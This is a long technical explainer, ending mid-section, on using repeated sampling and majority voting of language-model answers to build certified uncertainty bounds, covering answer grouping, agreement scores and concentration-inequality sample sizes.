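# Self-consistency of language-model outputs as a basis for certified uncertainty

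## What it means to certify a language model's answer

Because a language model chooses each piece of text partly at random, it often gives different answers to the same question. Researchers ask the model a question many times and treat the share of matching answers as evidence of how far to trust the result. In 2025 and 2026, several groups published methods for turning that evidence into guarantees with proven error rates. The value of these guarantees to a user depends on what they cover.

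In a school arithmetic problem, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bicycle trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rides between the stops, and the answer is 25 miles. If a model answers ten times, giving 25 nine times and 40 once, the nine matching answers are good evidence that it would keep answering 25 most of the time. They are much weaker evidence that 25 is correct, because a model that regularly overlooked the second stop would answer 40 just as consistently. The problem comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), where Google's PaLM-540B answered 40 when it generated a single solution by choosing the most probable next word at every step.

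### Why the answers vary

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and then, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes, makes a weighted random choice. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At zero the model should always choose the most probable token, and at higher values it is more likely to choose less probable ones. One different token early in a solution can change everything after it, so one run might compute 60 − 20 − 15 while another computes 60 − 20 and stops.

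Some variation remains even at temperature zero, which should remove it. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, got 80 distinct outputs from 1,000 runs of a large model at temperature zero, according to *GYROval* (2026). The lab, quoted in Willison (2025), attributes this to servers processing requests in batches whose size changes with the load. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes this "implementation randomness" from the intentional randomness of sampling. Users can't always control the intentional kind either. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts a temperature setting, but the setting has no effect, according to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026). Any statement about how often "the model" gives an answer therefore applies only to one model, one prompt and one service as it was running at the time.

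### The basic terms

With the question and the settings fixed, each possible final answer has some probability of coming up, and these probabilities make up the answer distribution. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, define this distribution over final answers only. A fixed rule extracts the answer from each response, so two responses that reach 25 by different reasoning count as the same outcome.

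Suppose that for Henry's trip the model gives 25 with probability 0.7, 40 with probability 0.2 and 45 with probability 0.1. The favoured answer, or mode, is the most probable one, whether or not it is correct. Here it is 25. The margin is the probability of the favoured answer minus that of the second most probable answer, here 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

The user sees only a finite sample of answers, not these numbers. The majority vote is the most frequent answer in the sample, even if its share is below one half. For example, 25 is the majority vote in a sample of four 25s, three 40s and three 45s. Agreement is the share of sampled answers that match the majority vote, so the opening example has an agreement of 0.9. Agreement estimates the favoured answer's probability, but with ten samples the estimate can be noticeably inaccurate. A model that gives 25 with probability 0.7 will produce at least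 nine 25s in ten samples about 15% of the time.

### From voting to confidence

Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency as a way to raise accuracy. They used chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples in the prompt lead the model to write out its steps before its answer. The usual practice at the time was to generate one solution greedily, choosing the most likely token at each step. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 40 solutions, extracted the final answer from each and returned the most common one. They hypothesized that a hard problem has several valid lines of reasoning that lead to its one right answer, whereas faulty lines of reasoning are less likely to reach the same answer as each other.

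Voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and from 35.8% to 48.3% on the algebra questions of AQuA. The method needed no checked answers or further training. Weighting each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for the solution made almost no difference (74.1% on GSM8K). The idea that a majority vote can correct individual errors goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785.

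The practice of reading agreement as confidence began with a supplementary experiment in the same paper. Wang and colleagues found that agreement correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, and they suggested that it could provide an "uncertainty estimate". *Mirror-Consistency* (2024) describes agreement as the most common confidence score based on repeated sampling. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the simplest version, in which six matching answers out of ten give a score of 0.6. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement as a proxy for confidence where nobody has checked the answers. According to Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), companies and researchers now use such scores to pass low-agreement questions to a more expensive model,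 decide how many samples to draw, and withhold answers that look doubtful. These uses all rely on an observed correlation, but a correlation on one benchmark does not establish that an answer with 0.9 agreement has a 90% chance of being right.

### A confidence score is not a certificate

The confidence score attached to an answer may follow the error rate closely or hardly at all, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone. Ding analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had drawn, 50 per question, from three sizes of GPT-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions with four options, and from the AIME mathematics competition. Higher agreement among a question's samples was associated with higher accuracy in every combination of model, prompt and benchmark, but only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20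 and 0.59. The full-sized GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of its GPQA results, and the majority vote was wrong in 48% of those. A few of the questions look mislabelled, which inflates the figure somewhat. In a much smaller check on the newer Claude Opus 4.7, with 48 questions and ten samples each, 36% of the high-agreement answers were wrong.

A certificate consists of a specific claim, an upper bound on the probability that the procedure issues the certificate when the claim is false, and the assumptions under which the bound is proved. For Henry's trip, the claim could be that 25 is the model's single most probable answer, and the rule could be to draw exactly ten answers and certify the claim if at least nine are 25. If the claim is false, another answer is at least as probable as 25, so 25 has a probability of at most one half. The chance of nine or more 25s in ten draws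 is then at most 11 in 1,024, or about 1.1%. This bound applies if the user named 25 before sampling. If the user instead chooses the most common answer after sampling, the bound doubles to about 2.1%, because another answer could also have reached nine by luck. Both bounds assume that the draws are independent and come from the same answer distribution, and that the user fixed the number of draws beforehand.

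The 1.1% bound limits how often the rule certifies a false claim. It does not mean that this particular claim is 98.9% likely to be true, because that probability also depends on how often the claims users test are false.

In *CITE*, Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) construct a practical certificate of this type. The user names an answer and an acceptable rate of false certification, say 5%, and the procedure stays within that rate even if the user decides when to stop based on the answers so far. They state that their guarantee concerns the model's answer distribution and is "logically distinct" from correctness.

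### Four claims about the same answer

A user who wants a certificate for the answer "25" may have any of four claims in mind. One involves a reference model, a larger or more trusted model whose decisions a cheaper one has to reproduce.

| Claim | In the case of Henry's trip | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is the model's favoured one | 25 is the most probable reply to the question as worded | Repeated answers to that question |
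| The answer survives changes to the question | 25 remains the favoured answer if "15 miles before the end" becomes "at mile 45" | Repeated answers to the altered versions |
| The answer is correct | Henry rides 25 miles between his stops | Questions with checked answers |
| The answer matches a reference model's | The reference model also decides on 25 | The reference model's decisions |

If the nine matching answers had been 40, the small certificate above would still hold, but it would certify a wrong answer as the favoured one. This is a systematic error, and more samples make a wrong favourite look more certain, as Mouzouni (2026) points out in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason agreement-based confidence scores level off as the number of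 samples grows. In *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, Li and Long (2026) took nine samples on each of 250 to 500 competition problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. A wrong answer outvoted the correct one on 28.4% of problems for GPT-4.1 mini and 27.2% for the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

An answer can also be correct when few samples agree with it. In the case just described, the right answer, 25, appears only once, while a wrong answer appears nine times. Agreement can also be low because a question has many right answers. A model asked to name a prime number might give ten different primes, all correct, with an agreement of 0.1. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) documents how agreement-based scores collapse on such questions.

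If the model favours 25 for the original wording but 40 when the second stop is "at mile 45", the first claim in the table holds but the claim about changes fails. Ding tested something similar by shuffling the options of 48 GPQA questions. The content of the majority answer stayed the same across the different orders on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. An answer can also be stable under rewording and still be wrong, since a model that always overlooks the second stop will answer 40 however the question is worded.

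Matching a reference model's answer does not show that an answer is correct. Suppose the correct answer is 25 and the reference model answers 40. A cheaper model that answers 25 is right but fails to match, while one that answers 40 matches but is wrong. Published estimates of how often two models share an error are hard to compare because they count different questions. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected free-text questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples and in its greedy response. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of these questions, which included some that it answered correctly. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models and found the same wrong option in 50% to 71% of cases, but counted only questions that both models got wrong, each with just three wrong options. Both studies found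 shared errors, so a user cannot treat a second model's agreement as proof.

### What the probability ranges over

In the small certificate for 25, sampling is the only source of randomness. The question stays fixed, and the 1.1% refers to hypothetical repetitions of the ten draws on that question. This kind of guarantee is per-question, so it applies to Henry's trip regardless of how the model answers other questions.

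Resampling a model cannot give the probability that its favoured answer to a fixed question is correct, because that answer is either right or wrong. An error rate requires a population of questions from which the present one is drawn. Li and Long therefore define the risk of a voting procedure as the probability of a wrong output when both the question and the model's samples are random. Mouzouni has a person check the top answer to 50 or 100 questions and derives a guarantee from the results by conformal prediction, a general method for turning checked examples into error bounds. This method gave GPT-4.1 a figure of 94.6% on GSM8K, which is an average over questions like those checked. Suppose a model always answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other ten. Its samples always agree and its average is 90%, but its chance of being right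 on any one question is either 100% or 0%.

A claim about agreement with a reference model is also usually about an average. Decision consistency is the share of inputs on which the cheaper model's final decision matches the reference model's. A claim about changes to the question can be about individual cases or an average. One can certify each rewording of Henry's problem on a list, or certify a rate over rewordings drawn at random from some source, in which case the claim must specify the source.

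Confusing consistency on one question with consistency across a set of questions leads to errors. In *Realized versus Population Reliability*, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026) ran a per-question test on AIME problems with Claude Haiku 4.5, certifying a question when one answer appeared to hold more than half the probability. The test certified 24% of the problems, but the leading answer's estimated probability, averaged over all the problems, was below one half. Even if every certificate was sound, it would have been a mistake to conclude from one of them that the model is generally consistent on AIME.

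### Independence and exchangeability

Per-question certificates usually assume that the samples are independent, meaning that once the question and settings are fixed, earlier answers don't help predict the next one. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe note that separate, freshly sampled requests with the same prompt meet this condition. It fails when a system generates one opening passage of reasoning and continues it ten times to save computation. If that passage leaves out Henry's second stop, all ten continuations may end in 40, and their agreement reflects one mistake rather than ten separate attempts.

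Exchangeability is a weaker condition, which requires only that every rearrangement of the same results be equally probable. The ten continuations are exchangeable because none has a special position in the sequence, although they are not independent. Guarantees built on checked questions typically require those questions and the new one to be exchangeable, so the new question must be as likely as any other to be the hardest in the group. If a user checks a hundred grade-school problems and then submits an olympiad problem, the condition fails and the certified average no longer applies.

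## When two answers count as the same, and how agreement is scored

A model that solves Henry's problem four times might write "25", "25 miles", "25.0" and "He rides twenty-five miles". A program that compares raw text would count four different answers, so a rule has to assign each response to an answer category before anyone can count votes. Every certificate is about those categories, so a certificate that 25 is the favoured answer depends on which responses the rule counts as 25.

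### Exact matching after normalization

The simplest rule is to extract a short final answer from each response, put it in a standard form and check whether the results are identical. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) take the final number from a solution to a word problem and treat 26 and 26.00 as the same. For multiple-choice questions they keep only the option letter. For instructions such as "List 3 colors as a JSON array", they record only whether the response complies, so two responses with entirely different colours count as agreeing.

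Anyone can rerun such a rule and get the same categories, but it misses equivalent forms that its designer did not foresee. In *Which Answers Agree?*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) applied a mathematical parser to 64 stored solutions per question from a small Qwen model. On one algebra question, four correct solutions ended in 11/2 and nine in 5.5, and the parser put the two forms in different categories. A cruder rule, which kept only the last boxed answer, left 36.5% of the outputs without a usable answer and lowered the accuracy of a nine-vote majority from 54.9% to 37.4%. On a variant of the same model that nearly always boxed its answers, switching to the cruder rule lowered accuracy by only about 0.1 points.

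### Grouping by meaning

Answers written as sentences rarely match word for word, so researchers also group them by meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) puts two answers in the same group if each entails (logically implies) the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" pass this test as answers to "What is the capital of France?".

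The first answer starts a group. The method compares each later answer with one member of each existing group, and adds it to a group if a language model judges that the two answers entail each other. If no group fits, the answer starts a new one. The method then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group c to get P(c), and computes the entropy −Σ P(c) log P(c), which is zero when all the answers share one meaning. If a provider hides the model's probabilities, the share of sampled answers in each group can replace P(c), and Farquhar and colleagues found that this version performs about as well.

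Mutual entailment can be too strict. A Llama 2 model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method counted them as different answers and reported uncertainty over a difference that probably did not matter.

Checking only one member per group also assumes that equivalence is transitive, which may not hold with an imperfect judge. Suppose the judge matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If A comes first, the procedure produces two groups, {A, B} and {C}. If B comes first, all three go into one group.

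Another approach, which takes less computation, converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and groups answers whose embeddings are close. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) uses distances between embeddings instead of entailment. But general-purpose embeddings reflect topic and wording as well as the key fact. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) rewrote correct answers, changing only the key fact. The embeddings of these contradictory pairs had an average similarity of 0.91, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Entailment models made the opposite mistake, giving an average score of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length.

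Hoche and colleagues then trained an encoder that reads each answer together with the question. They trained it to place correct answers to the same question close together and to move incorrect answers away from correct ones. When they used it in seven existing uncertainty scores, leaving the formulas unchanged, error detection improved in 120 of 126 comparisons. The comparison rule was therefore a major limit on performance, at least for these methods.

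Comparisons with human judgments suggest that automatic grouping is good but imperfect. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), entailment and embedding methods agreed with human annotators on roughly 80 to 90% of answer pairs. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found language-model judges about 94% accurate on short factual questions, with most errors on long-winded refusals. Sampling more answers does not necessarily correct for such errors. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) proves that the pattern of a judge's mistakes can change how quickly the best possible estimate of semantic entropy improves with more answers, even when the error probabilities are known.

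### Grouping programs by what they output

Programs with different code can do the same thing, and changing one character can alter what a program does. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, found that entailment models put most of the programs sampled for a task into a single group, although the programs behaved differently. The researchers instead used a language model to judge whether two programs would produce the same output for every valid input. Running the code confirmed 93 to 97% of the pairs that the model had judged equivalent.

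Running the programs is more direct. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) runs every candidate on the same fixed list of inputs and groups those that give identical results, including any error types, on every input. This is an approximation because no general algorithm can decide whether any two programs always agree, as *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) notes. For example, a program that returns a number unchanged and one that returns its absolute value count as the same answer if the list contains no negative numbers. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) uses symbolic execution, which traces a program with symbols in place of specific inputs and so covers many inputs at once.

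### Three scores for one set of votes

Once every response has a category, we can compute three scores from the counts. Let p₁ be the share of the most frequent answer, p₂ the share of the second most frequent, and so on. Agreement, or majority share, is p₁. The sample margin is p₁ − p₂, which estimates the margin in the answer distribution. Entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which rises as the responses spread out across answers.

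Suppose ten responses split 6, 3, 1 on one question and 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 on another. The entropy of the first split is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90.

| Score | Votes 6, 3, 1 | Votes 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sample margin | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Entropy | 0.90 | 1.23 |

Agreement is the same for both splits. The second split is more decisive when measured by margin, because its leader has no strong rival. If two voters switched from the leader to the runner-up, the winner would change in the first split but not in the second. However, the second split is more uncertain when measured by entropy, because its minority votes go to four different answers. The margin is more relevant to a claim about which answer the model favours, since only a strong rival could overtake the leader.

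In *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025) compared agreement, entropy and margin as confidence scores. They drew 40 responses per question from eleven models on nine reasoning datasets and measured the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. On GPT-4, margin scored 0.114, entropy 0.116 and agreement 0.119, while the better of two methods that asked the model to state its confidence scored 0.154. Agreement did best on Codex, an older OpenAI model, and on most open models. Most of the improvement from drawing more responses came with the first three to five, and it usually levelled off after 15 to 20.

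Lyu and colleagues recommend the margin or entropy for models trained on human feedback, and agreement for others, but caution that their direct evidence on the effect of such training comes from one pair of small models. Their entropy score differs from the one in the table because they divide entropy by the logarithm of the number of distinct answers and subtract the result from 1. This gives 0.18 for the first split and 0.24 for the second. The division reverses the order, so the split with the higher raw entropy counts as more consistent. Bouchard and colleagues divide by the logarithm of the number of responses, which keeps the original order. Readers therefore need the formula to interpret a threshold on entropy.

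### Weighting votes by confidence

These scores give every response one vote. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, give response i a weight based on a confidence score cᵢ that they obtain from the model itself:

wᵢ = exp(cᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ / T)

The answer with the largest total weight wins. T is a tuning constant, separate from the sampling temperature. When T is very large, the weights are nearly equal and the result is an ordinary majority vote. When T is close to zero, the most confident response determines the result. Suppose two responses to Henry's problem give 40 with confidence 0.5 each, and one gives 25 with confidence 0.9. At T = 1 the answer 40 wins with 57% of the weight, and at T = 0.2 the answer 25 wins with 79%.

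Wang and colleagues found almost no benefit from weighting votes by the probability of each solution. Taubenfeld and colleagues did better by asking the model whether its response was correct and weighting the vote by the probability it assigned to "yes". Across nine models and four benchmarks, ten votes weighted this way were as accurate as 18.6 ordinary votes on average. Of the confidence scores they tested, the best calibrated, a plain yes-or-no rating, helped least. They explain this with the example of a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% on hard ones. A score of 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot help choose between two answers to the same question because both get the same score.

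Weighting also changes what must be proved to certify an answer. The calculation behind the nine-out-of-ten certificate assumes equal, independent votes, so it does not apply to weighted shares like those in the example, where one of three responses carries 79% of the weight.

### Splitting and merging errors

A grouping rule can split equivalent answers or merge different ones. Suppose a model writes 11/2 three times, 5.5 three times and 6 four times. Correct grouping gives 5.5 six votes and an agreement of 0.6. Exact text matching treats 11/2 and 5.5 as different answers, so 6 wins with an agreement of 0.4. Drawing more samples does not fix this if the underlying probabilities are also 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A certificate that "6" is the most probable category would then be correct, but it would mislead readers about which number is most probable. Mouzouni shows that voting settles on the correct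 answer as samples accumulate if that answer's equivalent forms together hold more than half the probability. If 5.5 is correct, its two forms meet this condition with a combined probability of 0.6.

Merging different answers inflates the agreement score. If ten samples contain five different programs, two copies of each, the true agreement is 0.2. A judge that calls all ten equivalent gives a score of 1.0, and the nine-out-of-ten rule then certifies a favourite even though the five programs are tied. Merging is usually the more dangerous error for a certificate because it makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

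Unusable outputs can cause the same problem. Gui and colleagues examined stored answers from Vicuna-13B, an older open model, to a two-option sarcasm test. With nine responses per question, voting was right 68.3% of the time when it ignored invalid outputs, but only 19.2% when it counted them all as one shared wrong answer. The damage from a wrong merge also depends on the score. *Anchor and Check* (2026) observes that a wrong merge affects a comparison with one designated answer only if that answer is involved, but can change the sizes of several groups in an entropy calculation.

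### Fixing the rule before sampling

The small certificate's error bound holds only if the answer categories are fixed before the answers are drawn. A user who groups the answers after reading them can keep merging near-matches until nine out of ten agree, and then no bound holds. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, notes that open-ended answers can have several valid groupings, depending on phrasing and level of abstraction. For example, two answers that recommend different drugs of the same class match when grouped by drug class but not when grouped by individual drug.

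Trying five reasonable fixed rules on the same ten answers and reporting whichever one passes also raises the bound on false certification, from 2.1% to as much as 10.7%. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for detecting errors in answers about images, automatically tunes its similarity threshold to maximize a measure of error detection. A certificate could use a tuned threshold only if the user tuned it on other data and then froze it.

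When a rule compares the sampled answers with each other, the category of one answer can depend on which others are in the sample and on their order, as the example with A, B and C showed. The draws then no longer come from a single distribution over fixed categories. To avoid this, a user can draw a preliminary batch, choose one representative answer per group, and fix the representatives, the judge and its instructions. Each new answer then joins the first representative it matches, or a leftover category if it matches none. The leftover category may mix many answers, including ones the preliminary batch missed, so it must not be eligible to win. It can safely serve as a rival, because it is at least as probable as any single answer in it.

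### What a log has to keep

Many evaluation logs record only whether each response was correct, which isn't enough to reconstruct the vote. Gui and colleagues give the example of 20 valid responses, eight of them correct and identical. If someone draws nine of the 20 at random and takes a majority vote, the vote is right 20.5% of the time when the twelve wrong responses all agree, and 97.8% when they all differ. Agreement can't be recovered from the log either. It is 0.6 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

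Correctness labels alone left the accuracy of a nine-vote majority uncertain by 16 to 33 percentage points for four model configurations on SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options per question. Adding the number of invalid outputs reduced this uncertainty to 11 to 21 points, and also adding the number of options reduced it to 8 to 14. Even then, the logs were not enough to determine whether 17 votes were more accurate than nine on average for any of the four configurations. Knowing how many answers fall into each category removes the uncertainty completely, but only for the rule used to group the answers.

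Later checks require a log of the answer counts, the number of invalid outputs and the exact processing rule. If the log also includes the raw responses, others can apply a different rule. None of the datasets that Gui and colleagues used recorded random seeds, so nobody can check from those logs whether the responses were independent.

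## Certifying the favoured answer from a fixed number of samples

Suppose a user has fixed the grouping rule, can draw independent samples, and decides in advance to draw n of them and report the majority vote. The user wants to certify that this vote matches the model's favoured answer with probability at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, at most 5% of repeated n-sample votes on the same question would fail to return the favoured answer, counting a tie for first place as a failure.

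Cordero-Encinar and Duncan begin with an idealized case in which the user already knows the answer distribution. Real users don't know it, but this case shows what determines the number of samples needed. Let p₁ and p₂ be the model's true probabilities, rather than sample shares, for the favoured answer and the next most probable answer. Let k be the number of possible answers and δ = p₁ − p₂ the margin, which must be above zero because a tie leaves no single favoured answer.

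### From two verdicts to many answers

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, such as guilty and innocent. In the modern form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), each juror has the same probability, above one half, of being right, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right then increases with the (odd) number of jurors and approaches 1. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75.3% of the time with 11 jurors and 97.9% with 101.

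The two conditions are hard to satisfy together. Jurors who hear the same lying witness tend to make the same mistake, so their errors are correlated. Considering only cases with the same evidence can restore independence, but if that evidence is misleading, each juror is probably wrong more often than right. Similarly, samples drawn separately from a fixed model on a fixed question are independent, but on some questions the model favours a wrong answer. The certificate concerns the favoured answer rather than the correct one, so it needs no assumption about the model's competence.

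List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended the result to many options. They proved that if voters choose independently and one option is more probable than each of the others, the chance that it receives the most votes approaches 1 as the number of voters, n, grows. The option does not need more than half the votes. With probabilities of 0.35, 0.2, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, the first option wins outright in 88.3% of 51-vote elections and 97.4% of 101-vote elections. About 65% of the votes go to other options, but the strongest of these gets only about 20%. The favourite's expected lead over it grows in proportion to n, while random fluctuations in that lead grow only as √n.

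Convergence can be very slow when the options have similar probabilities. With probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the favourite wins outright only 33.8% of the time with 51 samples and 48.9% of the time with 1,001. A certificate therefore needs a bound that holds for the specific number of samples used.

### The Hoeffding bound

Suppose the favoured answer has probability p₁ and one of its rivals has probability pⱼ. Each sample scores +1 if it gives the favoured answer, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise. The total score is the favoured answer's lead over that rival, and the average score per sample has expected value p₁ − pⱼ. The rival can tie or beat the favoured answer only if the total is zero or less, so the average must fall at least p₁ − pⱼ below its expected value.

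Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of such a shortfall. For n independent scores between −1 and +1, the average falls at least t below its expected value with probability at most exp(−nt²/2). Setting t = p₁ − pⱼ gives a bound for this rival, and no rival's bound exceeds exp(−nδ²/2), the bound for the strongest one. The vote fails only if at least one of the k − 1 rivals ties or beats the favourite, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

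P(vote ≠ favoured answer) ≤ (k − 1) exp(−nδ²/2)

The right-hand side is at most ε when

n ≥ (2/δ²) ln((k − 1)/ε)

For probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the margin is 0.2 and k is 3. With ε = 0.05, the formula gives (2/0.04) × ln 40 = 184.4, so 185 samples are enough.

*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) applied this argument to majority voting over solutions sampled from a language model before Cordero-Encinar and Duncan used it. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) applies it to votes among randomly drawn members of an ensemble.

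### A sharper bound

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the expected score and the fact that scores lie between −1 and +1. It ignores how often the score is 0, although samples that go to neither answer cannot help the rival catch up. The Chernoff method uses the full distribution of scores. If the total score S is zero or less, then exp(−tS) is at least 1 for any positive t, so the probability of this event is at most the expected value of exp(−tS). Because the samples are independent, that expected value is

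(p₁e⁻ᵗ + pⱼeᵗ + 1 − p₁ − pⱼ)ⁿ

It is smallest when eᵗ = √(p₁/pⱼ), which gives the bound (1 − (√p₁ − √pⱼ)²)ⁿ. For the strongest rival, this is exp(−nI) with

I = −log(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)

where log is the natural logarithm. Hoeffding's proof starts in the same way but then replaces the expected value with a limit that holds for every score with the same range and mean. The Chernoff bound is therefore never the weaker of the two. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) derives a slightly looser version, with exponent (√p₁ − √p₂)², and uses it in the opposite direction, to limit the chance that a correct answer wins the vote when a wrong one is more probable.

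In the example, I is 0.0257, compared with 0.02 for Hoeffding. The required sample size also depends on how the rivals' bounds are combined. The simple method treats both rivals as if they were as strong as the 0.3 answer, while the more precise method adds up a separate bound for each. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also give a bound based on Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance of the scores.

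| Bound | Samples if both rivals count as the strongest | Samples if each rival has its own bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 185 | 151 |
| Bernstein | 155 | 127 |
| Chernoff | 144 | 117 |

The sharper calculation reduces the number of samples required from 185 to 117. The better exponent lowers it to 144, and treating the weaker rival separately lowers it to 117.

Even 117 samples are more than necessary. For the same probabilities, List and Goodin give exact failure rates of 6.3% with 51 votes and 1.3% with 101, and a normal approximation gives 5% at about 58 votes. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan prove that I is the true exponential rate at which the error falls, so the bound's exponent cannot be improved. The bound is loose largely because it omits a factor of about 1/√n. For samples of up to about 50, they compute the error exactly by summing the probabilities of all vote counts in which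 the favourite fails to win.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

The margin alone doesn't determine how many samples a vote needs. Suppose the favoured answer has probability 0.25 and each of fifteen rivals has 0.05. The margin is again 0.2, but the Hoeffding bound requires 286 samples because there are more rivals. The Chernoff bound requires only 72. For any given rival, most samples go to neither it nor the favourite, so the favourite's lead over it fluctuates much less than the Hoeffding bound allows for.

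Cordero-Encinar and Duncan measure this effect with a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared mean of the score against the strongest rival divided by its variance:

SNR = δ² / (p₁ + p₂ − δ²)

The ratio is 0.053 for the three-answer case and 0.154 for the sixteen-answer case. When the margin is small, I is close to half this ratio, so tripling the ratio cuts the number of samples needed to about a third.

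They also estimated the ratio from vote counts on MATH-500, where each problem has a difficulty level from 1 to 5, using two Qwen models further trained to give more concentrated answers. The ratio varied more on harder problems, where it was often close to zero for the smaller model. Hard questions therefore tend to need the most samples to certify.

### What a small margin costs

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of samples required. With three possible answers and ε = 0.05, the Hoeffding formula gives 185 samples for a margin of 0.2, 738 for 0.1, 2,952 for 0.05 and 73,778 for 0.01. Tightening the error limit increases the number much more slowly. At a margin of 0.2, reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.005 raises it from 185 to 300.

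This growth is inherent to voting in the worst case. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* that, however small δ is, voting with 1/δ² samples or fewer fails with a constant probability on some answer distributions. They contrast voting with best-of-n, which returns the sample that a scoring model rates highest. Best-of-n needs only about 1/δ samples, but its scorer must rank the correct answer first.

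*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) gives an early estimate of the number of samples needed and uses it to explain why the benefit of voting levels off. The paper calculates, very roughly by its own description, that 64 samples can distinguish the two leading answers only if their probabilities differ by about 0.25. Hoeffding's inequality requires 119 samples for the same margin and three possible answers.

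### Why the observed margin is not enough

A user of these formulas knows neither k nor δ. They could set k to the number of texts the model could write, which is finite because outputs have a maximum length. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token answers, and using that number for k raises the number of samples required in the example from 185 to about 5,900.

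Rare answers do not make the vote much harder. In the example, the last 0.2 of probability could be spread over a million answers without changing any number in the table, because no rare answer can get as many votes as the favourite unless the rare answers together get at least that many. But a user can rely on this only if they know the rare answers' total probability, and a sample may miss many of those answers.

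The margin is the more serious problem. The δ in the Hoeffding formula is the true margin, and substituting the lead measured in the sample does not give the chance that the vote is wrong. Suppose two answers have true probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, a margin of 0.002, and a vote of 100 samples splits 65 to 35. With the observed margin of 0.3, the formula gives an error probability of 1.1%. But among all votes on this question that split 65 to 35, the less probable answer leads 47% of the time.

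Hung and Fithian (2016) discuss this effect as the "winner's curse" in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*. The leader of a poll has probably had some luck, so its result tends to overstate its support. A pilot sample has the same weakness, so if a user estimates the margin from 20 answers and uses that estimate to choose n, n may be far too small.

The observed lead can still support a certificate if the user sets a threshold for it in advance. If the leader is not the favoured answer, its lead over the favoured answer is at least as large as its lead over the runner-up. The expected value of its lead over the favoured answer is zero or less, so Hoeffding's inequality limits how often chance makes that lead large. With n = 185 and k = 3 fixed beforehand, certifying the leader only when it is at least 37 votes ahead of the runner-up keeps false certification at or below 5%. This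 is consistent with the 47% figure, because the two nearly tied answers split 65 to 35 or more unevenly in fewer than 0.4% of votes.

### A test that needs only the votes

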